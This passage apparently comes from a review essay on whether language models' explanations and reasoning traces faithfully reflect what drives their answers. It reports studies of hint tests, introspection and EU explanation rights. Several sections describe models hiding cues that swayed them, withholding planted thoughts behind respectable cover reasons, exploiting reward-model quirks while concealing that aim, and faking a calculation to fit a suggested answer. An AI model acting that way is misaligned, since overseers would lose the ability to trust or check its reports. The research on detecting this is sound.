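| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
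| Metadata | Tags attached to the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | The hinted option always comes first | too few cases |

Across all the models, the rate was 69.7 percent. It ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but much of the difference may come from the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, against 39 percent in the earlier one. Young's hints were blunter, the standard for acknowledgement was looser, and the model may have changed between the studies.

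The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends on the judge. One AI judge counted 68.3 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's traces as acknowledging the hint, while a combination of keyword search and other judges counted 98.9 percent. A model that is unsure of its answer may also switch after any change to the prompt, so some traces that don't mention the hint may come from cases where the model didn't rely on it. Hint tests may also become uninformative for stronger models.

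Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including large and more recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Their cues were closer to everyday use of an AI assistant. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can learn whether the user is liberal or conservative from a summary of the user's views, or infer it from emails or browsing history. This information arrives either in the user's message or through a tool, as if the assistant had searched the user's mailbox. Among answers that matched the user's views, the researchers counted how often the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

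All 15 models recorded such decisions less often when they had to infer the user's views, and less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in a message. The latter gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points. The gap is a problem for anyone who relies on traces to supervise assistants, since assistants get much of their information through tools.

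However, some traces may omit the user because the cue did not affect the model's answer. Every question had two sides, and the cues favoured each side equally often. A model that ignored the cues but always took a side would therefore agree with the user about half the time, and the actual rate of agreement was between 43 and 58 percent. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue. Even in those cases, the model could have taken a side for some other reason, and its trace would then be accurate without mentioning the user.

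### Not mentioning and not knowing

A hint test counts how often a model fails to mention a hint, which may happen for different reasons. The network may contain no usable information about how the hint affected the answer, or it may contain that information without putting it into words. A model might learn to report the hint's effect honestly, but only if it has this information.

Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the model knows about its influence, either. The hint is part of the prompt, so a model can comment on a professor's opinion without knowing whether it changed the answer. In the study by Gema and colleagues, the 11 models that took a separate reading test could identify the user's side from the cue more than 80 percent of the time. That test measured whether they understood the cue, but not whether they knew how it affected their answers.

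Whether a model mentions a hint seems to depend partly on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Perhaps a model has more reason to comment on a misleading hint than on a helpful one. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. The models had already written about the hint by the time they answered, so they had the information that it was there. Young calls this suppression, but a model that only has to choose an option has little reason to discuss a hint in its answer.

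Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of withholding in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which almost always included Einstein. They then planted a thought in the model's reasoning trace as if the model had written it. Some thoughts were hateful, such as that the model must avoid Einstein because he is human and it hates humans. Others sounded reasonable, such as that pseudo-scientific groups have misused Einstein's name. Afterwards the researchers asked why Einstein was missing.

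Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen model in the study, dropped the expected item over 90 percent of the time with either kind of thought. It mentioned the reasonable thought in 70.9 percent of its explanations, but the hateful one in only 17.9 percent. Training that discourages hateful statements could explain this difference. A lack of access can hardly explain it, because both thoughts were in the same place and had almost the same effect. The other two models mentioned the thoughts less often, and the smallest mentioned the hateful ones in only 1 percent of its explanations. Instead, they gave respectable reasons, such as representing a variety of fields.

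Hao and colleagues also found that activation patterns related to sycophancy and deception were strong during these explanations. This fits with concealment, although the patterns might also respond to the unpleasant subject. The experiment has limited bearing on introspection in any case, because the thought that the models failed to report was written text rather than a hidden computation.

Developers can even train a model not to disclose something that its network represents. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the quirks of automatic scoring systems, and had penalised for mentioning those quirks. One quirk was that the systems supposedly gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for the quirks was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever the subject. Suppressing this feature and related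 ones cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent. The features therefore influenced what the model wrote, but it did not reveal its aim when asked.

The sum is different because a model has no obvious motive to hide how it adds. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has no insight into its method, which seems the natural reading. But they didn't try to teach the model to describe its rough estimate. Plunkett and colleagues found that models reported their weights much more accurately after practice with correct examples, so a poor report before such practice doesn't show that a good one is impossible.

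Zaman and Srivastava offer another reason for omissions. A network does many things at once, and an account in ordinary sentences has to leave some of them out. A trace without the hint may therefore be incomplete and not false. If so, a model should sometimes mention the hint when it has enough chances. They generated 128 traces for each question and estimated the probability that at least one out of k traces would mention the hint:

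1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of traces that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of n. With 16 traces and a professor's opinion as the hint, the probability reached almost 90 percent for Google's Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50 percent for two small Llama models from Meta. When the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares next to the options, more traces made little difference for any of the three models.

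This supports the claim that at least one model was able to mention the professor, but someone who reads a single trace can't count on finding a mention. If each trace had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, a set of 16 would contain at least one mention 89 percent of the time, but a doctor with one trace would find no mention 87 percent of the time. In the researchers' own check, only 36 percent of the mentions the AI judge found were real. False alarms add up over 16 attempts, so the true probability of a mention may be much lower.

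### What a later pass can read

Sarkar is right that the model writes its explanation in new runs, but those runs can use numbers stored during the earlier ones. Sarkar's conclusion depends on the model having no access to such information, which is false as a general description of how these models run.

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it ended the line with "green". The same intervention at other positions had no effect. The later forward passes must have used the plan stored at the line break, since the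 word "rabbit" was not yet in the text.

However, the model used its plan to write a poem and did not describe the plan. A model can report information only if it reaches the parts of the network that turn it into words, and it may not reach them. Atkinson and colleagues compared models that had learned a character's preferences equally well but differed in how well they reported them. In the good reporters, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the bad reporters, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. Since information moves through the layers in order, preferences that enter the computation at layer 49 may come too late for the parts of the network that put them into words.

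The models that report well are evidence that self-explanation is possible in principle, because their choices and reports appear to draw on some of the same internal representations. But these models were specially trained, and they report five numbers about imaginary shoppers, so they provide little evidence about how often ordinary explanations draw on the same representations as the choices they explain.

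Sarkar also asks more of an explanation than most people need. An accurate statement that blood pressure tipped the diagnosis would be faithful, even though it contains nothing about parameters or training data. Sarkar acknowledges that people don't describe their neurons when they explain themselves either. The doctor needs to know which factor tipped the diagnosis, and to report it the model needs only some information about what made a difference.

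### When the reasoning comes first

Defenders of reasoning traces argue that a trace, unlike an explanation written afterwards, can help cause the answer. Hao and colleagues confirmed this by planting thoughts in traces, which reduced the share of lists that included the expected item from over 99 percent to between 7 and 44 percent, depending on the model and the kind of thought. A planted order to leave out Einstein is cruder than ordinary reasoning, but it shows that the content of a trace can determine the answer.

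An explanation written before the answer can still be a reconstruction. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that a person had worked the answer out as 4. The model cannot compute such a cosine directly. Tracing showed that it worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. It wrote this down as the cosine, then multiplied by 5 to get 4, so a reader would think the calculation had led to the answer. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the root, and a wrong suggestion from the user did not change the result.

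Zaman and Srivastava tried to measure how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace. Let x be the question and c the trace that the model writes for it. Let x′ be the question with a hint and c′ the trace that the model writes after reading the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

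In the heart case, suppose the model gives NO a probability of 0.3 with the original record and trace. Adding the colleague's remark to the record but keeping the original trace raises the probability to 0.4, a direct effect of 0.1. Using the original record with the trace generated when the remark was present raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.6, an indirect effect of 0.3. Most of the remark's influence would then pass through the trace.

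With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions, in traces that did not mention the professor as far as their judge could tell. These traces therefore helped to produce the answers. But a trace can carry an influence without revealing it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as "a subtle bias that accumulates mostly silently". The colleague's remark might make the model a little more likely to dismiss the flat segment of the heartbeat recording, then a little more likely to dwell on the normal readings, until NO is the natural conclusion. Every step would have helped to cause the answer, but the doctor would not know that the remark had affected it.

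*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore requires a faithful trace to be sufficient, necessary, and complete. A trace is sufficient if the answer can be derived from it, necessary if the answer depends on it, and complete if it includes all the information from the prompt that matters to the answer. A trace can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A polished argument for NO is sufficient but not necessary if the model would have answered NO without it. The trace in the heart case could be sufficient and necessary but incomplete, because it omits the remark.

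Models often don't seem to need their traces. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that did not mention a hint and replaced each with three dots. The three small models changed their answers in more than 20 percent of cases in many of the tests, and in up to 60 percent. Two larger models changed theirs in up to 72 percent of cases when black squares had marked the hinted option, but hardly ever in most tests with a metadata hint. Young describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them, and how much the answer depended on the trace varied considerably from task to task.

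A trace is a better explanation than an account written afterwards when the answer depends on the trace and the prompt has little influence on the answer except through it. The doctor can then test a step by changing it. If the trace dismisses the flat segment as harmless, the doctor can replace that sentence with one that treats the segment as a warning sign and let the model continue. A switch to YES would show that the step mattered. Editing an explanation written after the NO can't show this, because the model has already made the decision. To discover the influence of the colleague's remark, the doctor would still have to delete it from the message and run the model again.

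## The view that an explanation should be judged as an argument

Some researchers think people should treat all of a model's reasons as arguments to test against the evidence, whatever produced them. For example, if a model answers NO and gives as a reason that exercise doesn't cause the patient angina, a doctor can check this against the record or ask the patient. The result of that check doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its answer.

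Herrewijnen and colleagues defend a version of this view in an opinion paper. They call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". An explanation is *actionable* if it helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them.

Their doubts about faithfulness rest partly on Sarkar's argument that models lack access to their own workings, but they also distrust the tests. A common test deletes the factors that an explanation names and checks whether the answer changes. But a language model may change its answer because someone removed a comma, or give two different answers to the same prompt for no visible reason. It may also keep its answer when the evidence is gone. Some models still classify a text as positive or negative after researchers delete every word that expresses a sentiment. If a doctor deletes the blood pressure and still gets a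 NO, the explanation may have been false, or the model may have treated the missing reading as normal.

Running each version many times would help, as would entering a high blood pressure instead of deleting the normal one. These problems make faithfulness harder to measure, but they are no reason to stop trying, and Herrewijnen and colleagues don't suggest stopping.

### Arguments in place of verdicts

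Herrewijnen and colleagues propose, as one use of language models, making technical explanations readable. Suppose a program has measured how much each entry in a patient's record influenced a prediction. A language model can turn the numbers into a paragraph for the doctor and a simpler one for the patient. Any faithfulness in these paragraphs comes from the measurements, so the language model doesn't need to introspect. It can still leave out a factor or invent a cause, so they want fixed output formats and a step that verifies the text.

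They would also use models to support people making decisions. The software would restrict the model to giving arguments, and the doctor would make the diagnosis. Sarkar had earlier suggested something similar for chatbots. When asked for an explanation, the chatbot would say that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its previous answer.

A group could use several models as advocates, each presenting a different point of view. This suits questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a post counts as hate speech. Herrewijnen and colleagues would judge such a system by whether the group considers more points, avoids settling on an answer too early and makes better decisions. They have not tested any of these uses themselves.

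### Two diagnoses for one patient

Suppose the model has to give the evidence for and against two explanations of the man's chest pain, heart disease and acid reflux, and may not choose between them. It might produce a list like this:

| Argument | What it supports | How the doctor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| One segment of the heartbeat trace is flat | Heart disease | Look at the trace |
| Exercise brings on no angina | Something other than heart disease | Read the report of the exercise test |
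| Pain of this type does not usually come from the heart | Something other than heart disease, possibly reflux | Ask the patient to describe the pain again |
| Reflux would not explain the flat segment | Heart disease, or a second cause besides reflux | Consult a textbook or a cardiologist |
| The record does not show whether the pain follows meals | Neither, until someone finds out | Ask the patient |

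The doctor can check the facts about this patient, the general medical claims and the steps from one to the other, just as they would if a student had written the list. The last row may be the most useful, because it gives the doctor a new question to ask.

These checks require expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor notices flawed reasoning or invented content. Checking also takes time, and a doctor who verifies every line might have finished sooner without the model.

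Even an expert can't tell from the list why the model chose these points or worded them as it did. Suppose the patient's record includes her sex, and because she is a woman, the model puts the flat segment last and describes it as a common, harmless finding. The model never mentions her sex in its arguments. Each sentence might pass the doctor's checks, and only a comparison with lists for an otherwise identical man would reveal the influence. Having the model argue both sides helps, since it probably has to mention the segment somewhere, but it can still make one side sound much stronger than the other.

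### What the reader relies on

The main objection to this view is that an explanation may mislead people if it misrepresents the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues largely accept this, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and that actionability should complement faithfulness, not replace it. Yet they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments rather than as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. It is hard to see how both positions can always hold.

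Whether an explanation needs to be faithful depends on what the reader relies on. A doctor who rules out angina during exercise after reading the test report is relying on the report, which is equally good evidence whether or not the model took it into account. Another doctor, who accepts the model's NO because the explanation sounds sensible, is relying on the model's judgement. This doctor takes the explanation as a sign that the judgement was careful, which makes sense only if the stated reasons had something to do with the answer. The warning about unfaithful explanations therefore applies to the second doctor but is too strict for the first.

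A convincing explanation is weak evidence in itself, because a fluent model can write one for a wrong answer too. The rule for updating odds shows how weak:

new odds = old odds × P(convincing case for NO | healthy) / P(convincing case for NO | ill)

Suppose the doctor starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the patient is healthy, a probability of 75 percent. The model writes a convincing case for NO for 95 percent of healthy patients and 90 percent of ill ones. After the doctor reads a convincing case, the odds become 3 × 0.95 / 0.90, or about 3.17 to 1, which is a probability of 76 percent. The doctor learns almost nothing from finding the case convincing, but may learn much more by checking its arguments, because a look at the report would reveal a false claim about the exercise test.

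The two percentages may well be close in practice. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

### When a good argument is enough

For some tasks, the reader can check everything that matters. A mathematical proof is valid if every step follows from the ones before, even if the model found it by luck. The New York lawyers could have searched a legal database to check whether the cases ChatGPT cited existed, instead of asking ChatGPT again. Sarkar gives the example of a model that writes spreadsheet formulas, whose users need to know what a formula does much more than how the network came up with it.

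A diagnosis is less clear-cut. The doctor can check each argument for heart disease or reflux, but then has to weigh them against one another, and can't look up how much a flat segment should count against a reassuring exercise test. The more of this weighing the doctor leaves to the model, the more it matters what really influenced the model.

A dispute about discrimination is about what actually caused a decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan and explains that her income is too low. Her income is low, and the bank's rules allow it to refuse her for that reason, so she can check every sentence of the explanation and find no mistake. But if the model would have approved a man with the same income, the bank has treated her worse because of her sex.

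An appeal can go wrong in a similar way. If the explanation gives her income as the reason, she may come back with proof of a pay rise. But if the model actually marked her down for her postcode, that proof won't help, and she has lost the chance to object that her postcode is weak evidence of whether she repays her debts.

People also need the real causes to predict what a model will do next, such as whether it will defer to a senior colleague's remark again. Developers need them to find out why a system failed and whether it will fail again.

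Herrewijnen and colleagues extend their proposal to models that make decisions on their own. They suggest that developers and regulators could use self-explanations to investigate such decisions, and that the people affected could use them to contest the outcome. A good argument is not enough for these tasks. The researchers accept that, when the stakes are high and no person is involved, self-explanations need to be supported by monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

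### Reasons that a company has to give

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a firm that rates people's creditworthiness.

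Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the actual assessment had rated her as not creditworthy, even for a payment of €10 a month. The explanation she received, which was not written by a language model, did not fit the decision.

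The right comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. If the actual assessment differed from the one CK had seen, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it came about.

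The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data about her would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

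The Court's standard therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. Even an excellent argument for refusing CK would not meet it if that argument had played no part in the assessment.

The Court did not consider whether a language model's own account could satisfy this standard, so any answer is an inference from the judgment. Such an account could easily be concise and clear, but it would be harder to show that it describes what was "actually applied". The company owes the explanation, so it needs some reason beyond the text itself to believe what its model has written.

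Counterfactuals could provide it. Suppose a language model assessed CK and wrote that she would have got the contract if her income had been €200 a month higher. The company could check this by rerunning the assessment with that income. The model would have saved the company some work by suggesting what to test and putting the result into plain words.

Omissions would be harder to deal with. The Court requires that people can understand which of their data the system used. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had listed date of birth, address and sex among the kinds of data that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. Confirming that income mattered would not show that sex had no influence. The company would also have to test the entries that its model left out.

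### Decisions that people make with a model's help

The GDPR right does not cover cases where a recruiter reads a model's assessment of a job applicant and then makes a real decision, but a right in the EU's AI Act can. The official text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets people demand an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to reach a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

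Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept this as the Act's general starting date. But it postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems in areas such as employment and education as high-risk.

Another amendment, found in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), concerns systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The Act will cover the organisations that supply or use these systems only if the design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Every system in use in 2026 predates the rules, so on a literal reading hardly anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. This too is an inference, and a court might read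 the provisions differently.

A model's own account could meet only part of this standard. The system's role depends on how the organisation used the output, for instance whether the recruiter looked at the application or just followed the model's ranking. The model normally has no information about that.

The phrase "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 is more open to interpretation, because the article does not contain the words "actually applied". An employer might argue that the recruiter's official reasons are enough. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants explanations under Article 86 to let consumers challenge AI decisions effectively. That would require something closer to the Court's standard for the GDPR.

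If the recruiter checked the model's arguments against the application and rejected the candidate because of them, those arguments were main elements of the decision, even if they did not influence the model's ranking. If the recruiter simply followed the ranking, the employer has to find out what produced it.

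## Whether a model knows its own behaviour better than an outsider does

An employer who needs to know what produced a ranking can ask the model that made it, but the model's account is more useful than an outsider's analysis only if the model has privileged access to its own workings.

The standard test for privileged access compares two models. Researchers record many of model A's answers, then train both A and an outsider, model B, on that record to predict how A would answer new questions. B should do about as well as A if the record is all they have to go on, but A should do better if it can also draw on something inside itself.

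### Two models that predict each other

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Looking Inward*. Their prompts began with words like "Suppose you were asked the following" and quoted a question. The model then had to state some property of the answer it would give, such as its second character, or whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B to make such predictions about themselves and about each other. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

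| Whose answers | Predicted by Llama 3 70B | Predicted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B's | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. A difference in capability can't explain this, because the more capable model would then have predicted both models better. Both were still wrong about their own behaviour more than half the time.

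The models were probably not just retrieving a stored description of themselves, a possibility Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself so that it behaved differently, without training it further in self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent.

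The ability was limited. When a question concerned a long response, the models sometimes did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour. The training also didn't clearly improve their results on other tests of what a model knows about itself. Binder and colleagues suggest that the network may use self-simulation, working out what it would answer and then reading off the property it was asked about. A network could do this for a short answer, but probably not for a page of text, because each word depends on earlier words that it hasn't written yet.

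### Four tasks without written reasoning

Naphade and colleagues tested ten newer models without fine-tuning them. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of its answer to an open-ended question, for instance the third.
- It predicts how it would settle an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it in writing.
- It reads one of its own responses and picks out which of several wordings of a question produced it.
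- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model has to guess the word.

The model must make its predictions without written reasoning. Otherwise it could write out the whole answer and copy the third word, which an outsider with access to the model could do just as well.

On average, a model did better than other models at these tasks when the behaviour in question was its own (p = 0.021). If models had no such advantage, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 2 percent of the time. It is less clear which other models were included in the comparison. In the text, Naphade and colleagues compare each model with the average of all the others, but the caption of the results chart describes an average of the best-scoring models. The difference matters because a model can easily beat an average that includes weak predictors and still lose to the best outsider.

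Naphade and colleagues also gave the outsiders no record of the model's past answers to learn from, and deliberately chose tasks on which different models respond differently. Without that record, an outsider can do little except guess that the model would give the same answer as the outsider, and on these tasks that guess is usually wrong. The result is therefore weaker evidence of privileged access than the crossed results for GPT-4o and Llama.

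Success at one task was a poor predictor of success at another. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best overall average, 66.9 percent, mainly because it recognised the right wording 60.7 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B led on both prediction tasks but recognised the wording only 42.2 percent of the time. Every model scored above 90 percent on the clues, which leaves little room for differences. A model may also guess well from its own clues simply because both copies make the same word associations. The benchmark did not detect a general faculty of self-knowledge in these models.

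The dilemmas allowed a further comparison. Let p be the probabilities of the two options after written reasoning, p′ the model's prediction of those probabilities, and p* the probabilities it gives when it simply answers on the spot. Naphade and colleagues measured how far apart these were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

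Suppose a model chooses the first option in a dilemma 80 percent of the time after reasoning. It predicts that it will do so 70 percent of the time, but gives 50 percent when it answers without reasoning. The prediction's divergence from the reasoned answer is about 0.03, compared with 0.19 for the quick answer. GPT-5.2 showed this pattern, which could mean that it anticipated where its reasoning would lead. But the request for a prediction may just have made it weigh the dilemma better. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that the request leads to "a more careful and broad analysis". In that case, the prediction is close to the reasoned answer because both are good answers, which doesn't require self-knowledge.

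Another of their experiments suggests how self-prediction could arise in ordinary training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer questions with randomly assigned words, then asked it "What will my first word likely be?" It had learned to name the assigned words, although that question appeared nowhere in its training. They think that in learning how to answer a prompt, the model also learned to give the same answer when asked what it would say.

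All of this concerns what a model will output. Naphade and colleagues also define *mechanistic introspection*, which would cover a model's activations and parameters, but they leave it to future research.

### Twins as outsiders

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model in the original test could predict itself best without any privileged access. GPT-4o and Llama were trained on different texts and differ in design, so each may predict the other poorly, as it would any unfamiliar model. A model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, so if similarity alone makes prediction easier, it will predict itself best.

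The remedy is to use outsiders that closely resemble the model. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. Some shared a design and training data and differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started.

Their first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model's probabilities directly reveal which of the two it is more likely to write:

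direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, 1 or 2, and computed its stated preference in the same way, using the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". If a model gives the first sentence 1,000 times the probability of the second, its direct preference is about 6.9. If it then answers "1" with a probability of 0.9, its stated preference is about 2.2. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than they follow its twin's direct preferences.

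Song, Mahowald and Hu found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves once similarity between models was taken into account. The models did well on both versions of the task, so they understood the questions, but the correlation between a model's stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. Stated preferences matched the direct preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. Models also had no self-advantage when they had to choose the better next word in encyclopedia articles, news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two have no correct answer, so shared knowledge of English could not have hidden a self-advantage there.

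This result does not refute the earlier one. Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves, and an ability that needs training won't show up in models that never received that training. Song, Mahowald and Hu also accept that larger commercial models might do better. But their experiment does undermine the inference from "A predicts A better than B does" to "A has privileged access", at least when B is as different from A as Llama is from GPT-4o.

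### An observer with the same budget

Song and others then discussed what "introspection" should mean, in response to Comşa and Shanahan (2025), who ask in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* whether a "lightweight" definition is enough. Under that definition, a model introspects if it correctly describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. One of Comşa and Shanahan's examples was temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks improbable tokens. A model wrote a sentence about elephants and judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

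*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose temperature is taken during sleep. On waking, the patient looks at the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anybody in the room could have read the thermometer. The paper therefore proposes a stricter criterion than an accurate report caused by the state it describes. A process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

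The criterion is easier to apply to explanations because it takes computation into account. Suppose a heart patient's record has 12 entries and the doctor wants to know which of them determined the model's answer. Changing one entry at a time takes at least 12 runs. If the doctor could get an equally reliable answer by asking the model once, that would be introspection, even though an outsider with more time could find out the same thing.

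Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the temperature experiment with two GPT and two Gemini models. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a computer game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature setting used for sentences that other models had written. They did no worse than the models that wrote the sentences, but none did better than chance.

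However, the software applies temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network never receives the setting as an input. At best, it could detect that the text contains words to which it had assigned low probabilities. Failure on this task is a good argument against the lightweight definition, but it is weak evidence about whether a model has access to its reasons, which, unlike the temperature setting, would have to be somewhere in the network.

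### Tendencies across many situations

People also ask models about their habits, for example whether they would give in if a user insisted on a wrong answer. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models showed such habits in nine sets of tests and had models predict those rates. They tested 12 models, counting Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice because each ran both with and without written reasoning. The table shows how well several kinds of prediction matched what a model did, averaged over models and tests.

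| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

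Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The 0.35 may be partly due to averaging, since an average of several predictions tends to be steadier than a single one, but this doesn't affect the comparison with the general question. When a model was shown its own past results, its predictions reached 0.19, while a separate model shown the same results reached 0.28. The frontier models were not clearly better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

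On some tests, the models behave so similarly that there is little individual behaviour to predict. On two tests of whether agents follow policies, however, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to each model. On those tests, models' predictions about "you" correlated better with their own behaviour than their predictions about agents in general did (0.11 against −0.09 on one test, 0.22 against 0.02 on the other). But other models' predictions about themselves correlated with that behaviour about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21), so this small lead is poor evidence of self-knowledge.

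The only consistent effect of the word "you" was that models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any school subject.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why fine-tuning can teach a model to predict single answers but gives it little grasp of its tendencies. The network computes its answer to a particular question within a single run, so training can connect a report to that computation. But no single run contains the rate at which a model gives in across hundreds of conversations. By this reasoning, a model is more likely to report accurately on one diagnosis than on its character, and the poor results for tendencies don't settle what it can say about a single case.

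### Descriptions of the inside of a network

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what happens inside a network, not only its outputs. The first task was to describe individual features of Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted the pattern of numbers for a feature into the explainer model's input as if it were a word. The explainer then had to say what kind of text activates the feature, for example "city names".

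A language model scored each description against a reference description. The researchers also tried the explainers on whole activations, which usually mix many features, and measured how well the descriptions predicted where in a text the pattern would be strong. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
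| Llama-3-8B, the preceding version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version for conversation | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, after matching its activations to the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B without this matching | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Reusing the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Self-explanation also needed less training data. With 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B reached 24 to 66 percent of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

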